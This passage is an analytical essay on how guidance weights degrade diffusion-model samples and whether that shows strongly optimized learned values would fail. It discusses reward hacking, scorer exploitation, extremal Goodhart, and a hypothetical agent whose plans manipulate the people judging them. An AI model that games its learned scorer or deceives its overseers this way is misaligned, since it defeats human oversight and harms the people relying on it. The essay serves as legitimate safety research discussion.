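# What degradation under strong guidance does and does not show about optimizing learned values

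## How guided generation works and what strong guidance does to samples

Diffusion models are programs that generate images, video, audio or text by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen all work this way. Without guidance, a diffusion model produces samples that resemble its training data. To get a particular kind of picture, engineers add guidance, which changes each step of generation so that the result scores higher on some condition or measure, such as whether it shows a corgi or whether people would like it. The strength of guidance is set by a number called the guidance weight, or in many papers the guidance scale.

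A moderate guidance weight makes pictures sharper and closer to the prompt. If the weight is too high, colours turn garish, samples start to look alike, and objects lose their shape. This interests people who write about AI risk because guidance often pushes towards a high number from a learned scorer, which is a model trained from examples to give an input a number, such as the probability that an image shows a dog or how much people would like it. Learned values are a far more ambitious learned scorer, meant to measure how good an outcome, plan or action is by human standards. The worry is that if pushing hard on a dog classifier ruins pictures of dogs, pushing hard on learned values could ruin much more. Whether that follows depends heavily on how guidance works, so that comes first.

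### From noise to image

Training starts from real images. The programmer takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε. In the notation of Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, a mathematical tutorial, the mixture at time t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean image) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as t grows. A neural network receives xₜ and t and predicts ε. Training adjusts the network until the squared error of that prediction is small.

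Generation reverses the noising process. The procedure that does this, called the sampler, starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats with the slightly cleaner result. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used 250 steps for most of their pictures and got decent ones with 25. The early, noisy steps determine the layout and overall colour, and the later ones fill in texture. Running the sampler many times from different noise produces a distribution of samples, which is the prior if nothing steers the sampler.

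Guidance depends on the fact that the noise prediction also provides an estimate of a gradient. Let pₜ(x) be the probability density of noisy images at time t. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log pₜ(x), has one number per pixel value and gives the direction in which a small change to x would raise its probability density fastest. Researchers call this gradient the score, but the output of a learned scorer is also a score, so "score function" here will mean the gradient. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the score function is (μ − x)/σ², which points towards the mean and grows with distance from it. There is no such simple formula for images, but the network's predicted noise, negated and divided by √(1 − ᾱₜ), is an estimate of the score function. Removing predicted noise therefore moves an image towards more probable ones.

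### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Once generation is a matter of following a gradient, steering it is easy: add another gradient. Dhariwal and Nichol, then at OpenAI, trained a separate classifier on noisy images to estimate p(c|x), the probability of a class c given an image x. Classifier guidance replaces the score function at each step with

∇ log p(x) + w · ∇ log p(c|x)

The second term gives the change to every pixel that raises the classifier's confidence in c, and w is the guidance weight. By Bayes' rule, the sum at w = 1 is the score function of p(x|c), the distribution of images of class c. When w is above 1, the implied target is p(x) · p(c|x)ʷ, which strongly favours images the classifier is confident about. If two images are equally probable under the prior, but the classifier gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.45, the target favours the first by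 a factor of 2 at w = 1 and by a factor of 1,024 at w = 10.

Dhariwal and Nichol found that a guidance weight of w = 1, which should be enough in theory, was too weak for a generator that had no class information of its own. The classifier assigned the samples about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, but they did not look like that class. At w = 10, the probabilities rose to nearly 100% and the corgis looked like corgis. In this case, stronger guidance from a learned classifier fixed a mismatch between its probabilities and how the images looked to people. Dhariwal and Nichol also reported that this tenfold increase did not produce adversarial inputs, meaning inputs constructed so that a model misjudges them.

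Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, were less comfortable with the classifier. It needed its own training on noisy images, and following its gradient looked a lot like an attack on it, which left open whether guided samples did well on classifier-based quality measures by fooling them. Their method drops the classifier. A single network learns to predict noise both with the condition and without it, because training blanks out the condition at random (a tenth or a fifth of the time worked well). At each step the sampler runs the network twice and combines the outputs:

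ε(x) + w · (ε(x, c) − ε(x))

A weight of 0 ignores the condition, 1 gives ordinary conditional generation, and anything higher exaggerates the difference the condition makes. The same formula applies to the network's estimate of the finished image. Suppose a pixel's predicted brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it. A weight of 7 gives 0.5 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.2, which is brighter than white.

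There is still a classifier in there, in a sense. Bayes' rule gives p(c|x) = p(x|c) · p(c) / p(x). Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to x; p(c) does not depend on x and disappears:

∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)

The right-hand side is the conditional score function minus the unconditional one, the same difference that classifier-free guidance multiplies by w. Substituting it into the rule for classifier guidance gives the rule for classifier-free guidance. A generator that can work with and without a condition therefore contains an implicit classifier, even though nobody trained it as one.

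That equivalence holds for exact score functions, but real networks only approximate them. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any classifier. Bradley and Nakkiran proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) that standard samplers do not in general produce the sharpened distribution p(x) · p(c|x)ʷ even when the score functions are exact. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that nonetheless adopted classifier-free guidance.

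### Guidance towards a reward

Nothing in the first rule requires a classifier. Put any function r(x) in place of log p(c|x) and the result is reward guidance. In practice r is often a learned model of human preference such as ImageReward, which takes a prompt and a picture and estimates how much people would like the result. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, treat both classifier and classifier-free guidance as special cases. The distribution that reward guidance aims for is the tilted distribution,

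p̃(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z

where λ is the weight and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting r = log p(c|x) and λ = w gives back p(x) · p(c|x)ʷ.

The exponential form gives the best tradeoff between reward and closeness to the prior, where closeness is measured by KL divergence. For distributions q and p, KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q. It is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For example, a generator that produces only the "best" one per cent of its prior's samples, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

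Now look for the q that maximises

(average reward under q) − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p)

*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) contains a short proof that the tilted distribution p̃ maximizes this expression. Substituting the definition of p̃ turns the expression into (1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p̃). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when q = p̃. Therefore, no other distribution gets more reward for the same KL divergence from the base distribution.

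*How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) works out the tilt in one dimension for a Gaussian prior with variance σ² and a reward −(x − a)², which is highest at a. The result is another Gaussian, with its mean shifted towards a and its variance reduced to σ²/(1 + 2λσ²), where λ is the guidance strength. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 and the reward peaks at 3, setting λ = 1 moves the mean to 2 and cuts the variance to a third. Average reward rises from −10 to about −1.3, and the KL divergence from the prior is 2.2 nats. Raising λ to 10 adds only about 1.3 more to the average reward, but it moves the mean to 2.86, shrinks the variance to under 0.05 and increases the divergence to 5.1 nats.

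The target distribution defined by the formula is itself less varied, so variety would fall even with a perfect reward and a perfect sampler. The prior limits how far the reward can shift the samples, and this limit weakens as λ grows. An image with zero probability under the prior keeps zero probability at every λ. But an image that the prior makes a million times less probable than another becomes equally probable once its reward is higher by 13.8/λ, since ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8. The required difference in reward is large at λ = 1, but only 1.4 at λ = 10.

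A scorer's mistakes could lead to scorer exploitation, in which the learned score rises while the quality it stands for falls. This is also called reward hacking or over-optimization. Dandapanthula and Boffi use "reward hacking" slightly differently, to mean over-optimizing the reward at the expense of fidelity to the learned distribution. Every tilt departs from the prior, including tilts that everyone is happy with, so departure alone cannot establish exploitation. Ugly pictures cannot establish it either, unless the score rose as the pictures got uglier.

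### What happens as the weight rises

Early papers already show most of this pattern. Ho and Salimans tested a range of guidance weights on a generator of 128-by-128-pixel images trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In their formula 0 means unguided, so the weights here are theirs plus one, to match the rule above. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and it penalises lack of variety as well as poor image quality. Inception Score goes up when a learned image classifier labels the pictures confidently. Without guidance, the generator had an FID of 7.3 and an Inception Score of 82. The FID was best at a weight of 1.3, where it was 2.4 and the Inception Score was 158. At a weight of 5, the Inception Score had risen to 421, about five times its unguided value, but the FID had worsened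 to 21.5, which means the images as a set matched real photographs less closely than the unguided ones did.

Much of the rise in FID from 1.3 onwards reflects lost variety rather than uglier pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol measured quality and variety separately for classifier guidance, using precision (the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones) and recall (the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones). With a generator that was already given the class, going from no guidance to a weight of 1 and then 10 raised precision from 0.69 to 0.82 to 0.88 and lowered recall from 0.63 to 0.52 to 0.32. Ho and Salimans did notice one visible oddity at a weight of 4, and wrote in a caption that strongly guided samples "display saturated colors".

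Those were small generators with class labels. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, ran a sweep on three text-to-image models and took the weight much higher. The results for Stable Diffusion XL, the largest of the three, with the weight held constant through each generation:

| Guidance weight | FID (lower is better) | Prompt match (CLIP) | ImageReward | Colour saturation |
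|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 30.7 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 73 | 31.8 | +0.21 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 73 | 31.8 | +0.16 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 79 | 31.3 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| 19 | 92 | 30.5 | −0.38 | 0.31 |
| 23 | 105 | 29.5 | −0.72 | 0.35 |

CLIP is a learned model that rates how well a picture fits a caption. Every measure except saturation improves up to a guidance scale of about 7, stays roughly level to 11, and then gets worse. In the sample images, Jiang and Ma describe posterized colours (flat bands where there should be gradual shading), washed-out textures and objects whose boundaries break up.

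CLIP and ImageReward, the learned scorers in the two middle columns, both give lower scores at a weight of 23 than at 3, so the damage to those pictures showed up in both scores. This doesn't rule out exploitation, because classifier-free guidance pushes on its own implicit classifier, which Jiang and Ma did not measure. In the ImageNet sweep, by contrast, the classifier-based score kept rising throughout.

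The sweep also exaggerates the damage because Jiang and Ma used only eight steps per image, which is very few. When they repeated the highest weight, 23, on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, increasing the steps from 8 to 32 lowered FID from 82 to 73 and raised ImageReward from −0.33 to +0.29. Saturation hardly changed, falling from 0.47 to 0.45, compared with 0.33 for real photographs. On that model, then, much of the structural damage came from using too few steps, but the garish colour did not.

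Variety is harder to judge from such tables. The diversity measure that Jiang and Ma used falls at first, then rises at high weights because distorted images differ from one another in meaningless ways. With 32 steps, most of the distortions disappear and the measure drops again. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways that strong guidance reduces variety. In the early steps it makes whole compositions alike, and in the late steps it makes details alike, to the point where cars in different samples are nearly identical.

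Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) give the fullest account of the colour problem in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*. They list oversaturated colours, excess contrast, simplified compositions and parts of a picture that do not fit together. They measure saturation as the average of the saturation channel after converting an image to hue-saturation-value form, and contrast as the spread of its greyscale pixel values. They attribute the oversaturation to one component of the guidance step, which acts much like multiplying every pixel value by a number above one. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, worked on the same artifacts in two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 3.5.

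What counts as a high weight varies between systems. Sadat and colleagues ran ImageNet generators at 2 to 4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 10 and Stable Diffusion XL at 15, and saw oversaturation in all of them. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that oversaturation begins at about 2 with autoguidance, a relative of classifier-free guidance that exaggerates the difference between a good generator and a weaker one. Engineers still choose fairly high weights for text-to-image work because unguided samples tend to be incoherent and ignore parts of the prompt. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, by Galashov, Pokle and colleagues, says that a large fixed weight makes samples look better but often makes them match the true distribution less closely.

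### The same rule applied to text

Most language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the image rule to the logarithms of those probabilities:

log P(next) + w · (log P(next | prompt) − log P(next))

The version without the prompt needs no special training, since one can delete the prompt and run the same model on the text so far. Suppose two candidate tokens each have probability 0.2 with the prompt, but without it the first has probability 0.05 and the second still has 0.2. At w = 1 they are equally likely. At w = 1.5 the first is twice as likely as the second, and at w = 3 it is 16 times as likely. Stronger guidance thus shifts probability toward the tokens whose probability the prompt raises most. Reward guidance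 also applies to text. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines one reward-tilted target for both image diffusion and language models that generate text by diffusion.

Useful weights for text are much lower than for images. Sanchez and colleagues mostly used 1.5, which raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, but lowered its score on trivia questions from 56.0% to 52.7%. Apart from saturated colours, the pattern seen in images is recognisable in text. On 164 Python programming tasks, a small code model solved 11.0% at the first attempt with no extra guidance, 11.8% at a weight of 1.1 and 8.6% at 2.0. With a hundred attempts per task, where variety helps, its success rate fell from 22.0% with no extra guidance to 20.1% at 1.1 and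 17.6% at 2.0. For school arithmetic problems, the prompt asked for worked reasoning and then an answer in a set format. Low weights made answers more likely to follow the format and to be correct. At high weights the answers still followed the format, but fewer were correct.

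## The argument from degraded samples to learned values

### Fragile values and ordinary faces

The worry that strong optimization would wreck learned values predates useful image generators. In *Magical Categories* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky retold a dispute with Bill Hibbard, who wanted engineers to train machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then to build more powerful machines motivated by that recogniser. Hibbard was proposing that a strong optimizer pursue a learned score. Yudkowsky predicted that the result would be a galaxy tiled with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard replied that the recogniser would by then be more accurate than any human, so tiny pictures of smiles would not fool it.

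Five months later, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky made the general claim that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no wish to avoid repetition would find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery or love, but not about whether there was any discovery or anyone to love, would live in a fantasy of its own making. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible. He thought that omitting a single value could be enough to destroy almost all of the future's worth, and that this was true of more than one value but not of all.

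The boredom example depends on maximization. Yudkowsky argues that most possible maximizers would explore only as much as was useful, then spend all their remaining time on the best option they had found. A mind that was missing the same value but optimized less thoroughly might just spend some of its time on dull activities.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that this argument concerns the wrong kind of mistake. Removing a whole component of human values ruins them, just as removing the nose ruins a face, but programs that learn to draw faces do not leave out noses. She pointed to thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows a new computer-generated face on each visit, and printed eight of its faces without picking the best. All looked like ordinary people. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that anyone who cared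 could make such failures very rare. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace suspected that writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people had not updated the conclusion for systems that learn from many examples.

Grace also treated fragility as a question of how far an AI's learned version of a person's values is from the values themselves. That distance need not be zero, since other people's values also differ from our own and most of us do not regard a future run by other humans as worthless. But training would have to make it small enough, and nobody knows how small that is. Grace expected more data to shrink the distance, and said that if AI learned her values as well as it had learned faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does. Her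 main exception was a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, since its real goals could be almost anything.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special. But he also quotes Yudkowsky saying elsewhere that if one had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly, a claim that does cover small errors. The closest Carlsmith has found to a formal argument for this claim is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimize it. Suppose a slightly wrong measure of value agrees fairly well with true value over a limited range of familiar options. Extreme optimization searches a far larger range, where the agreement may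 break down. If it does, the option with the highest measured value is no better, on average, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little.

The word "may" leaves open when and why the agreement breaks down, and Carlsmith says that someone still has to explain this. He is also unconvinced by the computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known remark that a system optimizing some variables will often set the ones left out of its objective to extreme values. One gap is that the system has no reason to push an omitted variable to an extreme unless doing so gets it a little more of something the objective counts. Carlsmith is also concerned that extremal Goodhart, as stated, applies to people. It implies that if two utilitarians had slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, either would ruin the universe by the other's standards if they could optimize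 it without limit. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than that, which is some reason to doubt that every small difference in values would be disastrous.

### Sampling and maximizing

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered Grace's face analogy in a comment: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He meant that Grace had looked at typical outputs. An AI that uses learned values to choose among plans looks for the plan with the highest score, so the corresponding test would be to look at the image that a face recogniser rates as most face-like.

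Other commenters replied that face generators don't do this. The website Grace used runs on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The website needs only the trained generator. It draws random numbers and shows the resulting picture, without searching for a high score. Diffusion models also draw samples, and running them with more computation does not turn faces into monsters. One commenter set all the generator's random inputs to zero to find its most typical face, and got a normal one.

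Soares's defenders thought this missed the point. The most probable output is often not the best one. For a program that writes essays, it may be a single word. One commenter agreed that nobody generates faces by searching for the image that maximizes the discriminator's output, but said this is because everyone knows it would fail. Another predicted that strange faces would start to appear if engineers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator against it. In ordinary GAN training, the discriminator keeps learning too, so it has a chance to correct any mistake the generator has begun to exploit.

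Grace inferred from these systems that neural networks can learn a complicated human concept without dropping essential parts. Soares's side looked at the same systems and thought that a network could do this and that maximizing what it had learned could still be unsafe. Both conclusions can be true, because the two sides mean different things by a "small" error.

Suppose a learned scorer V is never wrong by more than ε about the true value U, for any option at all. Let a be the truly best option and b the option that V rates highest. Then

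U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that b has the highest V. So even perfect maximization of V loses at most 2ε of true value. Grace is therefore right that, with errors like these, a small d is safe however strong the optimizer is.

Suppose, for illustration, that the scorer is exactly right about all but one option in every million, and hugely overrates that one. A test on 1,000 random options has a 99.9% chance of finding no mistakes, and a program that picks one option at random is almost always fine. But a program that scores ten million random options and takes the highest is more than 99.99% likely to have a mistake among them, and it will choose that mistake if the overrating is large enough. Cutting the error rate tenfold helps only until the program searches ten times as many options. Similarly, someone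 sampling faces would rarely get the green goo, but someone maximizing a scorer that rated goo above every real face would probably get it.

We cannot tell from ordinary samples which kind of scorer we have. Guided diffusion is more informative because increasing a single weight, λ, moves it from sampling towards maximizing. At λ = 0, the tilted distribution is just the prior, which is Grace's case. As λ grows without limit, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring images that the prior allows, which is close to Soares's case. Damage at high weights therefore looks like the evidence that Soares asked for.

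The prior still matters at any finite guidance weight, but the commenters disagreed about how much that would help with plans. One of Soares's defenders accepted that staying close to the prior keeps images realistic, but said it gives up quality for typicality. Little is lost with faces, because they are typical of the images a generator has seen. Most really good futures would look strange to us now, and an AI that stayed close to familiar plans could not reach them. The same commenter made the testable prediction that if engineers train a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces and steer it with a face classifier, it will be very hard or impossible to get faces that are not nightmarish. A commenter on the other side expected AI systems to plan the way diffusion models draw, and saw no reason to separate the learned values from the model of what is realistic, since engineers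 could improve both together.

### The six premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument from damaged pictures to damaged futures needs six premises:

1. A high guidance weight is strong optimization of a learned scorer.
2. The damage to the samples comes from the scorer's errors.
3. Learned values would have comparable errors.
4. An agent acting in the physical world could reach the situations where those errors lie.
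5. A capable agent would push its learned values that hard.
6. Nobody would catch the failure in time to correct it.

If all six hold, an agent optimizing learned values would bring about terrible outcomes that score very well, and people would not stop it.

The case for calling guidance strong optimization is better in many dimensions than in one. In the one-dimensional example from *How to Guide Your Flow*, a weight of 10 moves the samples a modest 5.1 nats from the prior, which is about as selective as keeping only the best one in 165. But KL divergence adds up over independent dimensions, so applying the same tilt to a hundred of them moves the samples about 510 nats, which no one could match by drawing samples and keeping the best. However, samplers do not in general reach their target distribution, and the only scorer in classifier-free guidance is its implicit classifier. Someone could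 therefore accept that reward guidance optimizes a learned scorer and still doubt that the most familiar garish pictures come from such optimization.

The damage may or may not come from the scorer's errors, meaning cases where it scores a picture higher than the picture deserves. If garish colours earn a high score, the error is in the scorer. But if they appear because the sampler takes steps that are too large, they would appear even with a flawless scorer, and the pictures would be evidence about step sizes.

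Engineers would probably produce learned values the way they produce today's image scorers, by fitting a neural network to a finite number of human judgements, which is the main reason to expect comparable errors. The judgements might also be worse because, as one commenter on Grace's analogy pointed out, people are much better at recognising a face than at recognising a good world. But a system able to judge plans for a society would have to be much more sophisticated than a classifier that recognises corgis, and it might make fewer or different mistakes.

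Some commenters said that learning was never the problem, because a superintelligence would understand human values perfectly well but might not act on them. That could be true, but it is a different argument. The argument from degraded samples concerns an agent that optimizes the values it has learned. If an agent ignores an accurate model of human values, the cause of the disaster is whatever it pursues instead, and images degraded by an inaccurate scorer have no bearing on that.

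The last three premises concern what happens once the errors exist. An image generator can set every pixel to any value, but an agent has to get its results through physics, other people and its own imperfect predictions. A plan as unrealistic as an over-guided picture might therefore fail when the agent tried to carry it out. People also lower the guidance weight when the pictures look bad, so anyone making the argument has to explain why a capable agent wouldn't similarly optimize less strongly. Finally, errors such as orange skin or a third eye are easy to see in a picture, but a plan that manipulated the people judging it would look fine to them.

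If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, there is about a 26% chance that all six are true. The conclusion is at least that likely, because learned values could also fail in ways that have nothing to do with image generators. Yudkowsky reached his view in 2009 without relying on diffusion models, so refuting a premise about images would remove the images as support for his view but leave his original reasoning unaffected.

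### How much the artifacts count as evidence

Even if every premise is plausible, the pictures might add little to what someone already believed. A likelihood ratio measures how much they add. Let F be the hypothesis that learned values are fragile, meaning that they would fail badly under strong optimization, and let E be the observation that strongly guided images have artifacts. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

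odds of F after seeing E = odds of F before × P(E | F) / P(E | not F)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the artifacts are if learned values are fragile than if they are not. A ratio of 10 is substantial evidence for fragility, while a ratio of 1 means the artifacts are no evidence either way, however dramatic the pictures are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts at even odds on whether learned values are fragile or robust. They think that artifacts at high guidance weights were 98% likely if the values are fragile and 90% likely if they are robust. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, so the artifacts raise their probability of fragility from 50% to about 52%.

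The 90% is high because there are good reasons to expect artifacts even if learned values are robust. The arithmetic of classifier-free guidance can produce pixel values brighter than white. Taking too few steps damages objects, as Jiang and Ma found on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Loss of variety is part of the tilted distribution and would happen even with a perfect reward. An engineer with no concerns about AI risk could have predicted that raising the guidance weight to 23 would produce ugly pictures.

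On the same numbers, finding no artifacts would have been more informative. Clean images at every weight had a 2% chance under fragility and a 10% chance under robustness, so seeing them would have cut the probability of fragility from 50% to about 17%. The argument could have failed this test, but artifacts were likely on either view, so finding them supports it only slightly.

Further examples of degraded samples add little evidence, because the generators share their methods. Once one over-guided generator has produced saturated colours at a high weight, people on both sides expect the next one to do the same, so the likelihood ratio for that next observation is close to 1. If someone mistakenly treated 100 such generators as independent observations and multiplied the odds by 1.09 for each one, even odds would become about 5,000 to 1 in favour of fragility.

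Grace's faces are strong evidence against the idea that learning systems tend to leave out whole components of a complicated concept, at least for faces. If networks often dropped essential features, a long run of faces with noses would be surprising. But the faces are little evidence about whether a learned scorer fails when something searches hard for its maximum. The likelihood ratio for that hypothesis is close to 1, because a good sampler would produce normal faces whether or not the scorer fails in this way.

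The corgi images in Dhariwal and Nichol are also weaker evidence against fragility than they seem. Raising the guidance weight tenfold made the images look more like corgis, but extremal Goodhart allows a slightly wrong measure to be a good guide over a limited range. Someone who expects disaster at the extremes can therefore also expect improvement before that.

Results on which the two views disagree would be stronger evidence. For example, scores might keep rising while people's ratings of the same images fall, and the damage might remain after engineers fix the sampler but shrink when they replace the scorer with a better one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that this result had a 90% chance if learned values are fragile and a 45% chance if they are robust. The likelihood ratio would be 2, so someone who started at even odds would move to a 67% chance that learned values are fragile.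 The ratio is only 2 because image scorers could have exploitable errors even if learned values had none, or had only errors that no agent could reach.

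## Whether the scorer or the sampling method causes the damage

The argument from degraded samples begins with two premises about image generators: sampling with a high guidance weight strongly optimizes a learned scorer, and the scorer's errors cause the damage. Researchers have tested these premises, partly on real generators and partly on examples simple enough to solve exactly.

High guidance weights can spoil samples through exact tilting, through the sampler or through the scorer. Exact tilting reduces variety even if the scorer is perfect and the sampler hits its target. The sampler does damage if it misses that target, for example because its steps are too large or it estimates the reward badly. The scorer does damage if it rates a bad picture above a good one, so that even a perfect sampler would produce the bad one. The argument about learned values depends on the damage coming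 from the scorer.

An engineer can separate these causes by changing one part at a time. Suppose a picture comes out garish, and the engineer reruns the generator with the same scorer and weight but a better sampler. If the picture now looks fine, the scorer's errors were not enough to spoil it. If it still looks bad, either the scorer or the tilt is responsible, and the engineer has to replace the scorer to find out which.

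### What exact tilting costs

No distribution gets more reward than the tilted one for the same KL divergence, so the tilt sets a limit that no sampler can beat. *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) works out this limit for classifier-free guidance, where the implicit classifier takes the place of the reward. The paper measures the gain from guidance as the rise in the average log-probability that the implicit classifier gives to the prompt, and compares it with the KL divergence from ordinary conditional generation (a guidance weight of 1). Along the limit, each small extra gain at weight w adds w − 1 times as much divergence. An extra 0.01 nats of gain therefore adds 0.01 nats of divergence at a weight of 2 and 0.07 nats at a weight of 8.

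These penalties apply to a perfect sampler with perfect networks. Metzer and colleagues also show that guidance multiplies the share of the generator's unconditional distribution that the samples cover by exp(−(gain + penalty)). With a gain of 1 nat and a penalty of 2 nats, the samples cover about 5% of what they covered before.

How quickly variety disappears depends on the prompt. Metzer and colleagues generated images with a 4-billion-parameter version of the image generator FLUX.2. At a guidance weight of 13, pictures of houses still showed different buildings. Pictures of corgis in space had lost most of their variety by 6.25, a recommended weight for that generator. Every corgi had the same pose, on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. The ordinary sampler used for these images may have made the loss worse, but some loss would have occurred with any sampler and any corgi scorer, however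 accurate.

### Over-optimizing a reward that has no errors

Dandapanthula and Boffi studied a case with a Gaussian prior and a reward given by a simple, exactly known formula, so errors in the scorer cannot cause the damage. They still found over-optimization, which they traced to the way practical samplers look ahead.

Halfway through generation, the image is still noisy and many different finished images could come from it. Exact reward guidance takes all of them into account. It follows the gradient of log h, where

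h(x, t) = the average of exp(λ r(X)) over the finished images X that could come from x at time t

Programs can't compute this average for a real generator, so they estimate it from k possible finished images. k is often small because each image takes computing time. If k is 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the program just follows the gradient of λ r at a single guess about the finished image.

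That push is too strong while the outcome is still uncertain. With a Gaussian prior and a reward of −(x − a)², the correct push is the average one-sample push divided by 1 + 2λv, where v is the variance of the finished sample given the current noisy one. Early in generation v is large, so the correct push is much weaker. Near the end v is close to zero and the two pushes agree, but the one-sample method keeps pushing even though it has already pushed too hard in the early steps.

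Dandapanthula and Boffi solved for the final result. Take one dimension, with a prior of mean μ and variance σ². Exact tilting and the one-sample method both produce a Gaussian with mean μ + T(a − μ), so T is the fraction of the way to the reward's peak that the mean travels. For the exact tilt,

T = 2λσ² / (1 + 2λσ²), variance = σ² / (1 + 2λσ²)

For the one-sample method,

T = √(πλσ²) · exp(−λσ²) · erfi(√(λσ²)), variance = σ² · exp(−2λσ²)

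Here erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z. The theorem assumes very small steps and a particular noise schedule, under which the finished sample does not depend on the starting noise.

With the exact tilt, T never reaches 1, so the mean always stops short of the reward's peak. With the one-sample method, T passes 1 when λσ² is about 0.85, and the mean overshoots the peak. The one-sample method's variance also shrinks exponentially in λ, while the exact tilt's variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/(1 + 2λσ²).

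Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is −(x − 1)² and λ = 1. The formulas give:

| | Mean | Variance | Average reward | KL divergence from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 1 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Exact tilt | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| One-sample method | 1.08 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 1.15 |

The one-sample method overshoots the peak at 1, but it also gets the best average reward in the table because its samples are tightly packed around a point near the peak. The method loses fidelity to the prior, which is reward hacking in Dandapanthula and Boffi's sense. It is not scorer exploitation, because the reward here is exact and the high average doesn't come from scorer error.

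In this example, the one-sample method acts mostly like the exact tilt with a larger weight. An exact tilt with λ of about 3.5 would reach the same average reward of −0.14, with a divergence of 0.98 nats. So most of the one-sample method's extra divergence comes with extra reward, and about 0.16 nats brings none. But lowering the weight does not fully correct the method. At λ = 0.55 it has the same variance as the exact tilt at λ = 1, but its mean is 0.77 instead of 0.67. The variances differ greatly at high weights. At λ = 5, the variance is 0.09 for the exact tilt and 0.00005 for the one-sample method.

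Using more samples to estimate h helps little. Dandapanthula and Boffi proved that the final distribution with k samples stays within a constant times √(log k) of the final distribution with one sample. Distance here means the furthest any point has to move when the points of the two distributions are paired as closely as possible. Raising k from 8 to 4,096 takes 512 times as many samples but only doubles this limit.

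The same samplers can also optimize too weakly. In another example, the prior has two equally likely clusters centred on −5 and 5, and the reward is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. At λ = 5, exact tilting would put 99.3% of the samples in the positive cluster. The one-sample method put 50.2% there, no better than chance, because the reward has no gradient within either cluster. Running the sampler four times and keeping the highest-scoring result put 93% there.

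This complicates the premise that a high guidance weight is strong optimization. Following a gradient is effective for improving a sample locally, and the one-sample method does this more strongly than its weight suggests. But gradient following is poor at finding better samples farther away. Soares's worry was about an AI that searches all plans for the one with the highest score, and this kind of guidance does not search that widely at any weight.

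### Correcting the push on a real generator

The Gaussian example suggests a repair that costs nothing to run. Reward damping replaces the constant weight λ with

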